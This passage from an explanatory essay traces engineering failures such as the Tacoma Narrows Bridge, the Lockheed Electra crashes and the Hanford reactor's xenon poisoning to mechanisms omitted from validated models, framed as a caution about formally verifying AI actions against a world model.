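# Engineering failures traced to physics omitted from validated models, and what they imply for verifying AI actions

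## How a model can pass its tests and still leave something out

Engineers use mathematical models to predict how a structure or machine will behave before they build it or use it in new conditions. They come to trust a model when its predictions match measurements. But trusted models were involved in some well-known failures: the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in 1940, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that far exceeded its predicted yield, the loss of two airliners in 1959 and 1960, and, in finance, the credit losses of 2007–08. A common explanation is that the calculations were sound but the model left out the factor that caused the failure. That explanation fits some of these failures much better than others. It also matters for proposals to let an AI system act only after a program has proved the action safe according to a model of the world, because the proof cannot account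 for anything the model omits.

### Models with few parameters

A low-parameter model is one that an engineer builds from stated mechanisms, with only a few adjustable numbers. A textbook example gives the sag of a beam that is fixed at one end and carries a load at the other:

sag = F L³ / (3 E I)

F is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material, and I a number that follows from the shape of the cross-section. Only E has to be measured, which a laboratory can do on a small bar of steel. The formula then applies to beams that nobody has built. Doubling the length, for example, makes the sag eight times as large. If a prediction is wrong, there are few places to look for the fault, and each has a physical meaning.

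Such models also have a very good record. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, a 2003 report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch judged that the vast majority of modern engineering design stays within conditions where the models have already been checked against experiments.

The beam formula deliberately omits shear, the sliding of the beam's layers past one another, which matters little in a long thin beam but a good deal in a short deep one. All modelling involves choices like this. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) lists discarding aspects of the real system as part of "abstraction", the ordinary work of making a model. The standard goes back to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA set out to improve how its staff develop, document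 and run models.

The statistician Anthony O'Hagan notes in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016) that models based on scientific laws, unlike statistical ones, have no built-in account of their own uncertainty. The beam formula returns a single number whether the beam is long or short, and nothing in the output shows that the number is less accurate for the short one.

### Solving, comparing and proving

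People use the word "verification" for quite different activities, and a good deal of confusion about trusted models starts there.

In engineering simulation, verification means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Roache (1998), borrowing from earlier writers, called it "solving the equations right". The analyst runs the program on problems with known exact answers and looks for programming mistakes, rounding errors and grids that are too coarse. These checks don't compare the program's results with real-world measurements, so a program can pass all of them even if its equations for a beam leave out shear.

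Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements of the real system. Roache's phrase for this is "solving the right equations". Oberkampf and colleagues hold to a narrow reading: validation establishes how closely the predictions and the data agree, and whether that agreement is good enough for some purpose is a separate judgement. They acknowledge that the US defence community uses the word for the judgement as well. So a statement that a model "was validated" may mean that somebody took measurements, or that somebody approved the model for a job. Agreement can also be accidental, because several errors may cancel and give the appearance of a good model. (Software engineers have yet another usage. For them validation asks whether a system meets the customer's actual needs, according to *the difference between verification and validation* (2010), a post by a writer who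 once drafted definitions for NASA.)

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement, given a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Such a proof covers every case in the model, whereas a test covers only one. But because the model is a premise of the proof, the proof cannot establish whether the model includes every cause that matters in the real world. Oberkampf and colleagues write that models of physics "cannot be proven correct; they can only be disproved."

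### The validated domain

A model's validated domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with measurements. Oberkampf and colleagues draw it as a region on a chart. The horizontal axis is a condition of use, such as speed, heat or vibration frequency, and the vertical axis is complexity, from a single part to a complete system. A second region marks the conditions in which people want to use the model. In ordinary engineering, the validated domain covers the region of use. For a new car body in a crash, or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere, the two overlap only in part. For many systems whose failure would have severe consequences, they do not overlap at all, because nobody can run an experiment under closely related conditions.

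A model may still be right outside its validated domain, but this has to be inferred from its past agreement with data. The strength of that inference depends on how well the physics is understood and how far the new conditions are from those tested. Measuring that distance is hard, and Oberkampf and colleagues call it "a topological question applied to an ill-defined space."

Another difficulty, which matters a great deal for the failures of 1940 and after, is that the chart's axes include only the conditions somebody thought of varying. If the outcome depends on a condition that no one varied or wrote down, a new use can appear to be within the tested region when it is actually well outside it. A similar problem arises when engineers test two processes separately and the real system combines them. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of nuclear reactors during failures, where they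 expect ignorance of the physics to contribute more to the uncertainty than random variation does.

### A wrong number and a missing cause

A model can be wrong because one of its numbers is wrong. If the laboratory measured E badly, the beam formula will give the wrong sag, and a better measurement will correct the error. A model can also be wrong because it has no term for a real cause of the system's behaviour, which is called an omitted mechanism. The beam formula, for example, has no term for shear, and changing the value of E will not add one.

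The trouble is that the two errors look alike in the data. Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to keep them apart in 2001. The method of Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, tries to correct for the misfit that remains between a model and the data even at the best-fitting parameter values. They tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation of O'Hagan's later lectures, the central equation is

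z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a measurement, x stands for the conditions of the measurement, and η(x, θ) is the model's output when its adjustable parameters have the values θ. The last term, ε, is measurement noise. The new term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output at the best parameter values. Fitting a model to data usually leaves δ out. Any misfit must then go into the noise or into θ, and if it goes into θ, the effect of a missing cause looks like a slightly different parameter value.

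Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published a small example in 2014 that shows how badly this can go. A machine turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine also has friction, which takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the work it actually delivers is

0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The model omits friction. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) fitted the straight line to simulated measurements from different ranges of effort. Each entry below is the estimate of θ, with its error bar in brackets.

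| Number of measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate settles near 0.57, while the error bar shrinks from 0.029 with 11 measurements to 0.012 with 91. As a result, the true value goes from about three error bars away from the estimate to more than six. As O'Hagan puts it, "with more data we become more sure of these wrong values." *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) uses the same machine and also reports that the estimate converges to the wrong value as it becomes more precise.

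Within the tested range, the fitted line stays close to the real machine's output. At x = 4 the line gives 2.28 and the machine gives 2.17. The error bars imply a scatter of about 0.2 in each measurement, roughly twice that gap, so the curve in the machine's output is hard to detect without a lot of data. Outside that range, at x = 20, the line gives 11.4, with an error bar of about 0.24, but the machine delivers 6.5.

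A model can fail even when all its parameters are correct. Replacing the fitted efficiency of 0.57 with the true value of 0.65 makes the prediction at x = 20 worse, raising it to 13, double the true result. The fitted value was too low, which slightly offset the friction missing from the model.

Test results sometimes show signs that a model has left out a cause. One sign is an estimate of a physical constant that changes with the test conditions, when it should stay the same. In the bottom row of the table, the estimate falls from 0.605 to 0.529 as the tests move to higher effort. Another sign is a pattern in the leftover errors. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between the data and the fitted model vary smoothly with the test conditions, instead of scattering randomly as pure noise would. Both signs require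 data from a range wide enough for the missing cause to have a visible effect.

Adding δ only partly solves the problem. When O'Hagan let δ be any flexible curve, the estimate of θ became much less certain and stopped getting worse with more data, though it still missed 0.65. Predictions became good between the measured points but not far beyond them. For any value of θ, some curve δ makes the sum match reality perfectly, so data alone cannot determine how much each contributes. O'Hagan expects better results if the modeller also specifies that δ is zero at no effort and increasingly negative after that, but this requires already knowing something about the friction.

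### Why the sign of the damping matters

Several of the failures were vibrations, and for those a single term in one equation decides the outcome. Picture a weight on a spring, moving up and down. Let q be its distance from the resting position, v its velocity and a its acceleration. Then

m a + c v + k q = 0

where m is the mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The number c is the damping, the strength of a force proportional to velocity. When c is positive that force always opposes the motion, as friction and air drag do. The vibration loses energy at the rate c v². Since v² is never negative, the sign of c settles whether energy drains out or flows in. For light damping the size of the swings follows e^(−ct/2m), which shrinks over time if c is positive and grows if c is negative.

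If each swing is 6 per cent smaller than the last, the motion roughly halves after a dozen swings and has almost vanished after a hundred. If each swing is 6 per cent larger, the motion doubles after a dozen swings and would be more than three hundred times its original size after a hundred, unless something broke or otherwise limited the motion first.

Negative damping needs a source of power, but that source can be steady. *Self-oscillation* (Jenkins, 2011) explains this with a violin. The bow moves steadily in one direction. Its friction on the string is stronger when the two move at nearly the same speed than when they slide past each other, so the bow pulls the string forward harder than it resists the string's return, and the string gains energy over a full cycle. A steady wind can likewise add energy to a structure whose motion alters the airflow around it.

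In resonance, the more familiar explanation for a large vibration, the damping is positive and an outside force pushes at regular intervals. The response is large only when the frequency of those pushes is close to the structure's natural frequency. Even with no damping, resonance makes the swings grow by equal amounts, whereas negative damping multiplies them. An engineer guarding against resonance checks for outside forces that repeat near the natural frequency, and a structure can pass that check even if a steady wind will shake it apart.

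Ordinary tests can also miss negative damping. Engineers can measure a structure's stiffness, k, by hanging weights on it, and its damping, c, by setting it swinging in still air. Both measurements may be excellent, but neither includes the extra force that a moving airstream adds in proportion to the structure's velocity. The resulting error is better described as an omitted mechanism than as a wrong value of c, because the model leaves out the air's response to the structure's movement, and a more careful still-air test would not have revealed it.

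### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to a bridge, a bomb and a portfolio of mortgages.

- What did the model describe, and which simplifications did its makers choose knowingly?
- What did the tests compare with measurements, and over what range of conditions?
- What was missing, and was it a cause or only a better number?
- Who already knew about it? A mechanism that nobody had discovered is a different problem from one that specialists in the next field had published years before.
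- What changed? Earlier designs had often left out the same mechanism without harm, until someone built longer, flew faster or launched on a colder day.
- How well does the case fit the description "validated but incomplete"? In some cases no one had tested the model in any serious way, and in others people had the warning in hand and went ahead.

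## Flutter: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940, and the Lockheed Electra, 1959–60

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge over an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for 120, according to the engineering magazine STRUCTURE. In September 1959 a Lockheed Electra airliner lost a wing in flight over Texas, and within six months another did the same over Indiana. The cause in all three cases was flutter, a vibration that draws energy from a steady airstream because the structure's movement changes how the air pushes on it. The bridge designers' theory did not include flutter. Aircraft engineers knew about the kind that broke up the Electras, but they had assumed that the engine mounts would stay stiff enough to prevent it.

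### Deflection theory

In a suspension bridge, the deck hangs from cables that run over towers. A heavy vehicle pulls the cables out of shape, and the deck bends. To limit the bending, nineteenth-century builders began running deep steel frames, called stiffening trusses, along the sides of the deck, which they analyzed much as they would a simple beam. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York (1903), with trusses 40 feet deep, was the last major bridge in that tradition.

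The Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a better calculation, called deflection theory, in 1888. *Thresholds for hanger slackening and cable shortening in the Melan equation* (Gazzola and Sperone, 2017) derives it in a few steps. Let x be the distance along the span, q the weight of the bridge per unit length, and H the horizontal pull in the cables when they carry only that weight.

1. Under the bridge's own weight the cables hang in a parabola with curvature q/H, and the deck is flat.
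2. Traffic adds a load P. The deck moves down by w, and because the hangers barely stretch, the cables move down by w too.
3. The deck carries part of P by bending. That part is EI w'''', where EI is the deck's bending stiffness and each prime stands for one differentiation along x.
4. The cables carry the rest. Their pull rises to H + h, and their curvature changes to q/H − w''. A cable supports a load equal to its pull times its curvature, so the cables' share of the traffic is (H + h)(q/H − w'') − q.

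The two shares add up to P, which gives

EI w'''' − (H + h) w'' + (q/H) h = P

This is Melan's equation as Wang (2026) writes it in *On the well-posedness and efficient approximation for the classical Melan equation*. The second term represents the cable's resistance to a change of shape. A taut cable has this resistance even if the deck has no stiffness, and the resistance grows with H, so a heavy bridge with flat cables is stiff because of its weight. Once designers counted this effect, they could justify much lighter trusses, which made bridges cheaper. *Existence, uniqueness, and approximability of solutions to the classical Melan equation* (2025) credits the saving with making long spans practical.

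Tacoma's figures show how strong the argument was. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the bridge's stiffness and cable tension. With those values, when one half of the main span moves down and the other half moves up, the deck's bending stiffness supplies only about 1.5 per cent as much resistance as the cable tension. A deck ten times as stiff would have needed far more steel and raised the total resistance to this motion by only about 13 per cent.

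### An 8-foot girder on a 2,800-foot span

The New York engineer Leon Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. By the 1930s he was among the leading authorities on long suspension bridges.

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, drew the first design for Tacoma, a conventional bridge with trusses 25 feet deep and an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration, which was paying much of the bill, thought this was too expensive, and the state hired Moisseiff. He argued that the trusses "may practically be omitted" if the cables were flatter and the side spans shorter, as STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) recounts. He replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. The bridge cost $6.4 million. It was also very narrow, because the forecast traffic justified only two lanes.

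According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, the older rule of thumb limited the span to 150 times the depth of the stiffening. The dimensions below come from the Washington State Department of Transportation's (WSDOT) *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

| Design | Main span (ft) | Depth of stiffening (ft) | Width (ft) | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
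| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 90 | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 74 | 209 | 31 |
| Eldridge's plan for Tacoma, 1938 | 2,600 | 25 | 39 | 104 | 67 |
| Tacoma as built, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 39 | 350 | 72 |

Deflection theory had a good record by then. Wang writes that experience since the Manhattan Bridge has continuously confirmed its accuracy, and engineers still use it for preliminary design. The George Washington Bridge, with a span of 3,500 feet, had stood since 1931 with almost no stiffening. But it was far heavier and wider than the bridge at Tacoma, and the Golden Gate's main span was about three and a half times as heavy as Tacoma's. Moisseiff's design went beyond its predecessors in both slenderness and narrowness, and its deck was very light.

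The record also did not cover what the wind would do. Melan's equation predicts how far a deck sags under a stationary load. It does not include time or velocity, and it cannot represent twisting because w, the sag, is a single number at each point along the bridge. Gazzola and Sperone complain that the usual formulas for one term in the equation, the extra cable tension h, may be off by about 5 per cent on average, but correcting that error would not have added the effect of the wind.

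Designers treated wind as a steady push that, in WSDOT's description of the theory, could only move the bridge sideways. Three engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's plans in August 1938 reasoned the same way. They wrote that the bridge's unprecedented narrowness "should give no concern" because deflection theory had proved that the only limit on it was how far the deck could swing sideways before drivers became uncomfortable or afraid. They had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening, but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". Another reviewer thought the design was probably sound but still urged the state to consider widening the bridge. The state went ahead without widening it.

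Under these engineers' standard, the bridge was safe by a wide margin. Steady wind pressure rises with the square of the wind speed, so the pressure at 42 miles an hour is only about an eighth of the pressure at 120.

### Four months of warning

Contractors noticed the deck moving while they were laying the floor, and Moisseiff assured them that it was not a problem. After the bridge opened, drivers came for the thrill of watching cars ahead disappear behind the waves in the road, and the bridge became known as Galloping Gertie.

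The deck's motion did not simply increase with wind speed. According to STRUCTURE, observers once recorded movements of 48 inches in a breeze of 3 to 4 miles an hour, but at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles an hour. If wind acted only as a steady push, the deck would have moved more in stronger wind, so these observations were already a sign that the designers' model of wind was incomplete.

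The bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the problem. He built a 54-foot model and tested it in wind from different directions. Meanwhile, crews fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers, which did little, and diagonal stays near mid-span, which slipped. They also anchored the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first storm. Moisseiff said he had seen similar but smaller movements on two other new bridges, including the Bronx-Whitestone, and apparently had no cure to suggest. Farquharson proposed either cutting holes in the solid girders to let the wind through or adding curved shields to deflect it. The authority chose the shields and had already ordered the steel when the bridge fell.

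Everyone involved was studying vertical motion, because the bridge had shown no other kind. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a teaching note, states that engineers had established before the collapse that this motion was self-limiting and unlikely to do harm. They seem to have been right about the vertical motion. Eldridge told a newspaper that the bouncing in no way affected the safety of the span.

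On the morning of 7 November the deck was rippling about 38 times a minute, with eight or nine still points along its length. A few minutes after ten o'clock the motion changed abruptly. The two halves of the main span began to twist in opposite directions, about 14 times a minute at first and later 12, until the roadway tilted 45 degrees each way. At 11:02 a 600-foot piece fell, and most of the rest of the span followed within minutes. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car. (Videos of the collapse show the twisting half as fast again as it was. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, traced this to technicians who assumed the wrong film speed.)

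### How a steady wind makes a deck twist

Take a slice of the deck well away from the towers, and let θ be its angle from level. Write θ̇ for the speed at which it turns and θ̈ for the rate at which that speed changes. In still air

θ̈ + b θ̇ + ω² θ = 0

where b is the damping and ω sets the natural frequency of twisting. This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with an angle in place of a distance.

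Wind adds a twisting force. For small movements, MIT OpenCourseWare approximates it as a₀θ + a₁θ̇, one part that depends on the deck's angle and one that depends on how fast it is turning. Both coefficients change with the wind speed, which is itself constant. Moving them to the left-hand side gives

θ̈ + (b − a₁) θ̇ + (ω² − a₀) θ = 0

At Tacoma a₀ was small and only shifted the frequency a little. The outcome depends on a₁. In a light wind a₁ is negative, so the air adds to the damping and the bridge is steadier than on a calm day. As the wind rises, a₁ climbs through zero and becomes positive. Once it exceeds b the total damping is negative, and the size of the swings follows

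e^((a₁ − b)t/2)

which grows with time. No outside force in this equation repeats at any frequency. The deck needs only a small initial twist and a steady wind above the critical speed.

In *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2000), Allan Larsen proposed a mechanism that produces a positive a₁, and Green and Unruh describe it in detail in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*. Seen end-on, the deck and its two upright girders formed a squat, very wide H. As the upwind edge rises through level, air breaks away from it and a large vortex forms above the deck. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls the edge upward, in the direction it is already moving. The vortex then drifts downwind across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed.

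Suppose it crosses in half the time of one full twist. While it is over the upwind half of the deck, that side is rising. By the time it reaches the downwind half, the deck has reversed and the downwind side is rising. The vortex pulls with the motion all the way across and keeps adding energy. If it takes exactly one full twist to cross, it pulls against the motion as much as with it, and the net work is zero. For a deck of width B twisting f times a second, this break-even comes at a wind speed of

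U = 4 f B

Song and colleagues use 12 metres for B and 0.19 for f, which gives a wind speed of 9 metres a second, or 20 miles an hour. The wind on the day of the collapse was about twice as fast, close to the half-twist case.

Film of the collapse supports Larsen's account. In a few frames, dust from the breaking concrete shows a large vortex crossing the deck as it twists. But Green and Unruh point out that the simplest version of his model predicts the wrong change in damping at high wind speeds.

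### What the 1941 inquiry found

The federal government appointed a board of three: Othmar Ammann, who had designed the George Washington Bridge; Theodore von Kármán, a leading aerodynamicist; and Glenn Woodruff, a bridge engineer. They delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, on 28 March 1941, less than five months after the collapse.

STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2* reprints their conclusions. The bridge was well designed against "all static forces, including wind, usually considered", and the materials and workmanship were good. It failed because the wind caused excessive oscillations in an extraordinarily flexible structure. They added that rigidity against static forces does not necessarily protect against dynamic ones. They thought a clamp holding the north cable to the deck at mid-span had slipped that morning and probably started the twisting.

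The board drew cautious conclusions about the kind of motion involved. It attributed the vertical waves to turbulence and found no convincing evidence of "aerodynamic instability" in them. It wrote only that the twisting motion, once started, tends to grow at higher wind speeds.

The measurements in the report were clearer than that. A Caltech professor named Dunn had mounted a short section of model deck in a wind tunnel, let it twist, and measured how quickly the motion died away at different wind speeds. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, calls this a key part of the inquiry. The damping was positive at low wind speeds and turned negative at a critical speed, as the equation above describes. Beyond that speed, according to Green and Unruh, it became more negative roughly in proportion to the wind speed. The critical speed was 4fB, the value Larsen's reasoning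 gave six decades later.

The board's wind-tunnel work also included a 1/234-scale model of the complete bridge, but Song and colleagues note that it failed to give a reasonable critical speed. The investigators learned more from a short section of the right shape than from this model.

### The argument over resonance

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* explained it as resonance, comparing the bridge to a pendulum tapped at the right moments. Textbooks repeated this explanation, and from the 1960s a widely used classroom film included a title with the words "start of resonance vibration". A storm wind doesn't gust regularly enough to cause resonance, so some authors attributed it to vortices instead. In a steady wind, vortices peel off alternately from the top and bottom of a blunt object, pushing it at regular intervals.

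Billah and Scanlan disputed this account in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1991. Their strongest argument was that the vortices formed much more often than the bridge twisted. For a fixed deck of this shape, the number of vortex pairs per second is about 0.11 times the wind speed divided by the girder depth. With a wind of 18.8 metres a second and girders 2.4 metres deep, that comes to nearly 0.9, and Billah and Scanlan put it at about 1. The bridge was twisting 0.2 times a second. Pushes that come four or five times per twist help and hinder the motion about equally, so they can't build it up. Billah and Scanlan instead described the motion as self-excited. The two accounts also differ in their predictions for rising wind, because a resonance peaks at one wind speed and then falls away, whereas negative damping gets stronger, as it did in the 1941 tests.

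Song and colleagues tested the rival explanations in a large computer simulation of air flowing past a moving bridge. The deck started at rest in a steady wind of 18 metres a second. Vertical waves appeared first, close to the vortex frequency and with a wavelength like the one observers recorded in 1940. Then a twist developed and grew exponentially, at 0.19 cycles a second. So resonance with vortices seems to explain the vertical galloping, which did no serious damage, but the twisting that broke the bridge was flutter.

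A third view holds that the structure could have turned vertical motion into twisting without aerodynamic forces. In Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola's models, vertical motion above a certain energy suddenly transfers energy to twisting. For the deck's waves on the morning of the collapse, their threshold was 82 million joules. But in the simulation by Song and colleagues, twisting became dominant when the vertical motion had less than 1 million joules. The twisting stopped growing when they switched off the wind partway through, and it still grew when they prevented vertical motion. Joseph McKenna's models relied on the hangers going slack, but Farquharson, who walked out onto the twisting deck, reported that they had not.

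The simulation used air far more viscous than real air and left out the structure's own damping, so the computed twist may grow too fast. Its critical speed still agrees with several wind-tunnel studies. The twist stayed below one degree at a wind speed of 8 metres a second but grew at 9.

That result doesn't explain why the bridge had stood still in winds of 35 miles an hour if flutter could start at 20. One plausible explanation is that the ties would have hindered this kind of twist until the clamp holding them slipped, but engineers still disagree about the trigger. The tunnel tests, the film and the simulation agree on how the twisting grew, so WSDOT's description of the exact cause as a mystery seems too strong for that part of the failure.

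### What people could have known in 1938

Wind had wrecked or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, by WSDOT's count. J. K. Finch, a Columbia University professor, listed such failures in an engineering journal four months after the collapse and concluded that the difficulties "were not new--they had simply been forgotten." *Performance of the Menai Straits Bridge Before and After Reconstruction*, by Billington and Deodatis, records a more recent case, a gale that damaged that Welsh suspension bridge in 1936, two years before Moisseiff's design.

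Buonopane and Billington, in *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993), find that wind-induced motion was a main reason nineteenth-century builders adopted the stiffening truss. Deflection theory then showed, correctly, that deep trusses were largely unnecessary for carrying traffic. Designers therefore left them out, and lost a protection against wind that their calculations did not account for.

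The 1941 board wrote that engineers had not realised that forces which had destroyed "much lighter and shorter" bridges would affect one of this size. It did not claim that the earlier failures were unknown. Engineers had assumed that a bridge this large would not be affected, and nobody had tested that assumption.

Probably no one could have calculated the flutter in advance from theory alone. Scanlan notes that by the later 1930s aeronautical engineers had good mathematics for the flutter of thin wings, but it does not apply to a blunt H-shaped deck, and one attempt to use it for Tacoma in the 1940s was a mistake. Dunn's measurements, however, required a short model, a wind tunnel and a way to time the decay of a swing. Somebody could have made the same measurements in 1938 if a bridge designer had thought to ask for them.

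Tacoma therefore fits the description "validated but incomplete" well, though not perfectly. The theory was accurate for the loads it covered but had no term for the mechanism that destroyed the bridge. However, the design also went well outside earlier proportions, and the finished bridge visibly oscillated for months. The record of success was also weaker evidence than it looked. The Golden Gate Bridge had counted as a success for nearly two decades before builders added bracing in about 1955. A section model that Farquharson and a colleague tested after the Tacoma collapse showed strong instability in twisting, and Scanlan rated the bridge's stability as only marginally acceptable even with the bracing.

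Engineers kept deflection theory and added aerodynamics. The 1950 replacement bridge has trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, open gratings that let air through, and hydraulic dampers. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes it as otherwise similar to what Eldridge first proposed. Federal rules now require a wind-tunnel test of the preliminary design of every bridge built with federal money.

### The Electra

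Aircraft makers, by contrast, routinely checked new designs for flutter. In a 1938 paper on engine mountings, E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne had already described the mechanism that later destroyed two Electras.

The Electra was a four-engined airliner that entered service in January 1959. Its turbine engines drove large propellers and sat in housings, called nacelles, that stuck out in front of the wing. On 29 September 1959 a Braniff Electra broke up near Buffalo, Texas, killing all 34 people on board. On 17 March 1960 a Northwest Electra lost its right wing in severe turbulence near Tell City, Indiana, killing 63. The Federal Aviation Agency cut the Electra's permitted speed, first to 275 knots and then to 225, and let it keep flying while Lockheed and NASA looked for the cause.

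They found whirl flutter. A spinning propeller is a gyroscope. Tip its axis upwards and it also swings sideways, so a disturbed propeller on a springy mount traces a small circle with its hub. The airstream acts on the tilted propeller as well, and part of the force points along that circle and pushes the hub around it. A simplified energy balance shows what decides the outcome. If the hub circles at a frequency ω, the air supplies energy in proportion to sω, where s measures the sideways force for a given tilt and rises with airspeed. Damping removes energy in proportion to cω². The whirl therefore grows when

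s > c ω

A stiff mount makes ω high, and with the Electra's mounts intact, the right-hand side was larger by a wide margin at any speed the aircraft could reach. Other propeller aircraft had similar margins, and for two decades engineers considered whirl flutter to be of only theoretical interest.

A cracked or broken member in the mount lowers the mount's stiffness, so the hub circles more slowly, ω falls, and the airstream can make the whirl grow at ordinary cruising speed. As the whirl grew and loosened the nacelle further, the whirl's frequency dropped from about five cycles a second towards three, near a frequency at which the wing readily vibrates. The nacelle then shook the wing until the wing broke. Unlike at Tacoma, resonance played a part in this last stage of the destruction.

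NASA tested a one-eighth-scale model of the aircraft in a wind tunnel at its Langley laboratory. The model was stable with the mounts at their design stiffness, but the propeller went into whirl flutter when the stiffness of an outboard mount was greatly reduced. Lockheed's own calculations and tests supported this finding, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated both accidents, attributed them to whirl flutter. It remained uncertain what first weakened the mount on the Braniff aircraft. Lockheed stiffened the mounts and nacelles and strengthened the wings across the whole fleet, and the modified aircraft returned to full speed from early 1961.

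The two failures need different remedies. Nobody could have found the danger at Tacoma by trying other values of EI, H or q in Melan's equation, because no values of these produce negative damping. Somebody had to add the air's response to the deck's movement to the equation, which meant knowing or suspecting that it mattered. With the Electra, the equation for whirl flutter already contained everything needed to predict the crash. Engineers had used the stiffness of an undamaged mount, and measuring it more carefully on a new aircraft would only have confirmed their answer. They needed to ask how low the stiffness could fall in service and repeat the calculation with that value. US airworthiness rules now require manufacturers to show that an airliner stays free of flutter after any single element of the structure supporting an engine has failed.

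## Nuclear reactions left out: the Hanford B reactor, 1944, and the Castle Bravo test, 1954

In September 1944 the first full-scale plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up and lost power within hours. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released about two and a half times the predicted energy and spread fallout over inhabited islands. In both cases the physicists had left a nuclear reaction out of their calculations. Hanford's engineers had built in enough spare capacity to overcome the effect, although they did not know which reaction would cause it, but the safety arrangements for Bravo had no comparable reserve.

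### Counting neutrons

A uranium nucleus that splits releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. One of them has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going. Of the others, some escape through the reactor's surface, and the materials inside absorb the rest. At Hanford those materials included graphite, cooling water, aluminium tubes, control rods and uranium-238, which turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron. The designers' central number was

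k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the power rises. Operators hold it at 1 by sliding control rods in and out. The reactor's reserve, called excess k, is the amount by which k would exceed 1 with the rods fully out.

To calculate k, the physicists added up how strongly each material competes for neutrons. For each one this is proportional to

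N σ

where N is the number of nuclei and σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily one nucleus absorbs a neutron. Physicists measure cross-sections in units called barns. The sum could cover everything the builders put into the reactor, because somebody could measure those materials beforehand. But splitting uranium also creates dozens of new kinds of nuclei, called fission products, and nobody had measured how strongly most of them absorb neutrons.

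Bankoff, one of the engineers involved, writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that the calculation predicted the fuel needed for a chain reaction very well, even though all the measurements behind it were made at or near zero power. His figures are hard to reconcile with the official history (he says the reaction needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but it began with fewer than 900). In both accounts, though, the trouble appeared only once the reactor was producing power. The reactor was designed to run at 250 megawatts. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, that was nearly a hundred times the previous record, held by the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

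### A reactor that stopped and recovered

The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, describes the reactor's startup. Operators began loading uranium on 13 September 1944, and by the 19th they had fuel in 901 channels. They started production late on 26 September. At 1.40 the next morning they raised the power to 9 megawatts, less than 4 per cent of the design figure, and k began to fall. They kept pulling the control rods out to compensate, until they could pull no further and the reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor was able to run again, but the reaction then faded a second time.

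People at the site suspected the water or the air. One theory was that a pipe had leaked into the graphite, and another was that the reactor's radiation was making boron, a strong neutron absorber, settle out of the river water onto the tubes. John Wheeler, a physicist who had been working with DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, drew a different conclusion from the timing, which he explained in the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler’s Interview (1965)*. The reactor recovered by itself, so the absorber had to be something that decayed. The absorber had also taken hours to build up, so the reactor had to be making it indirectly, by producing a harmless parent nucleus that lived for some hours and then turned into the absorber, which also lived for some hours.

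Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that Wheeler found three pairs of nuclei that might explain the loss of reactivity. Three small teams each calculated how one pair would behave and compared the result with the recorded loss. The pair that matched was iodine-135, with a half-life of between six and seven hours, and xenon-135, with one of about nine. To check this, Enrico Fermi, who had built the first chain-reacting pile, used the two half-lives to calculate where the control rods should have been at each moment, and his results agreed with the log.

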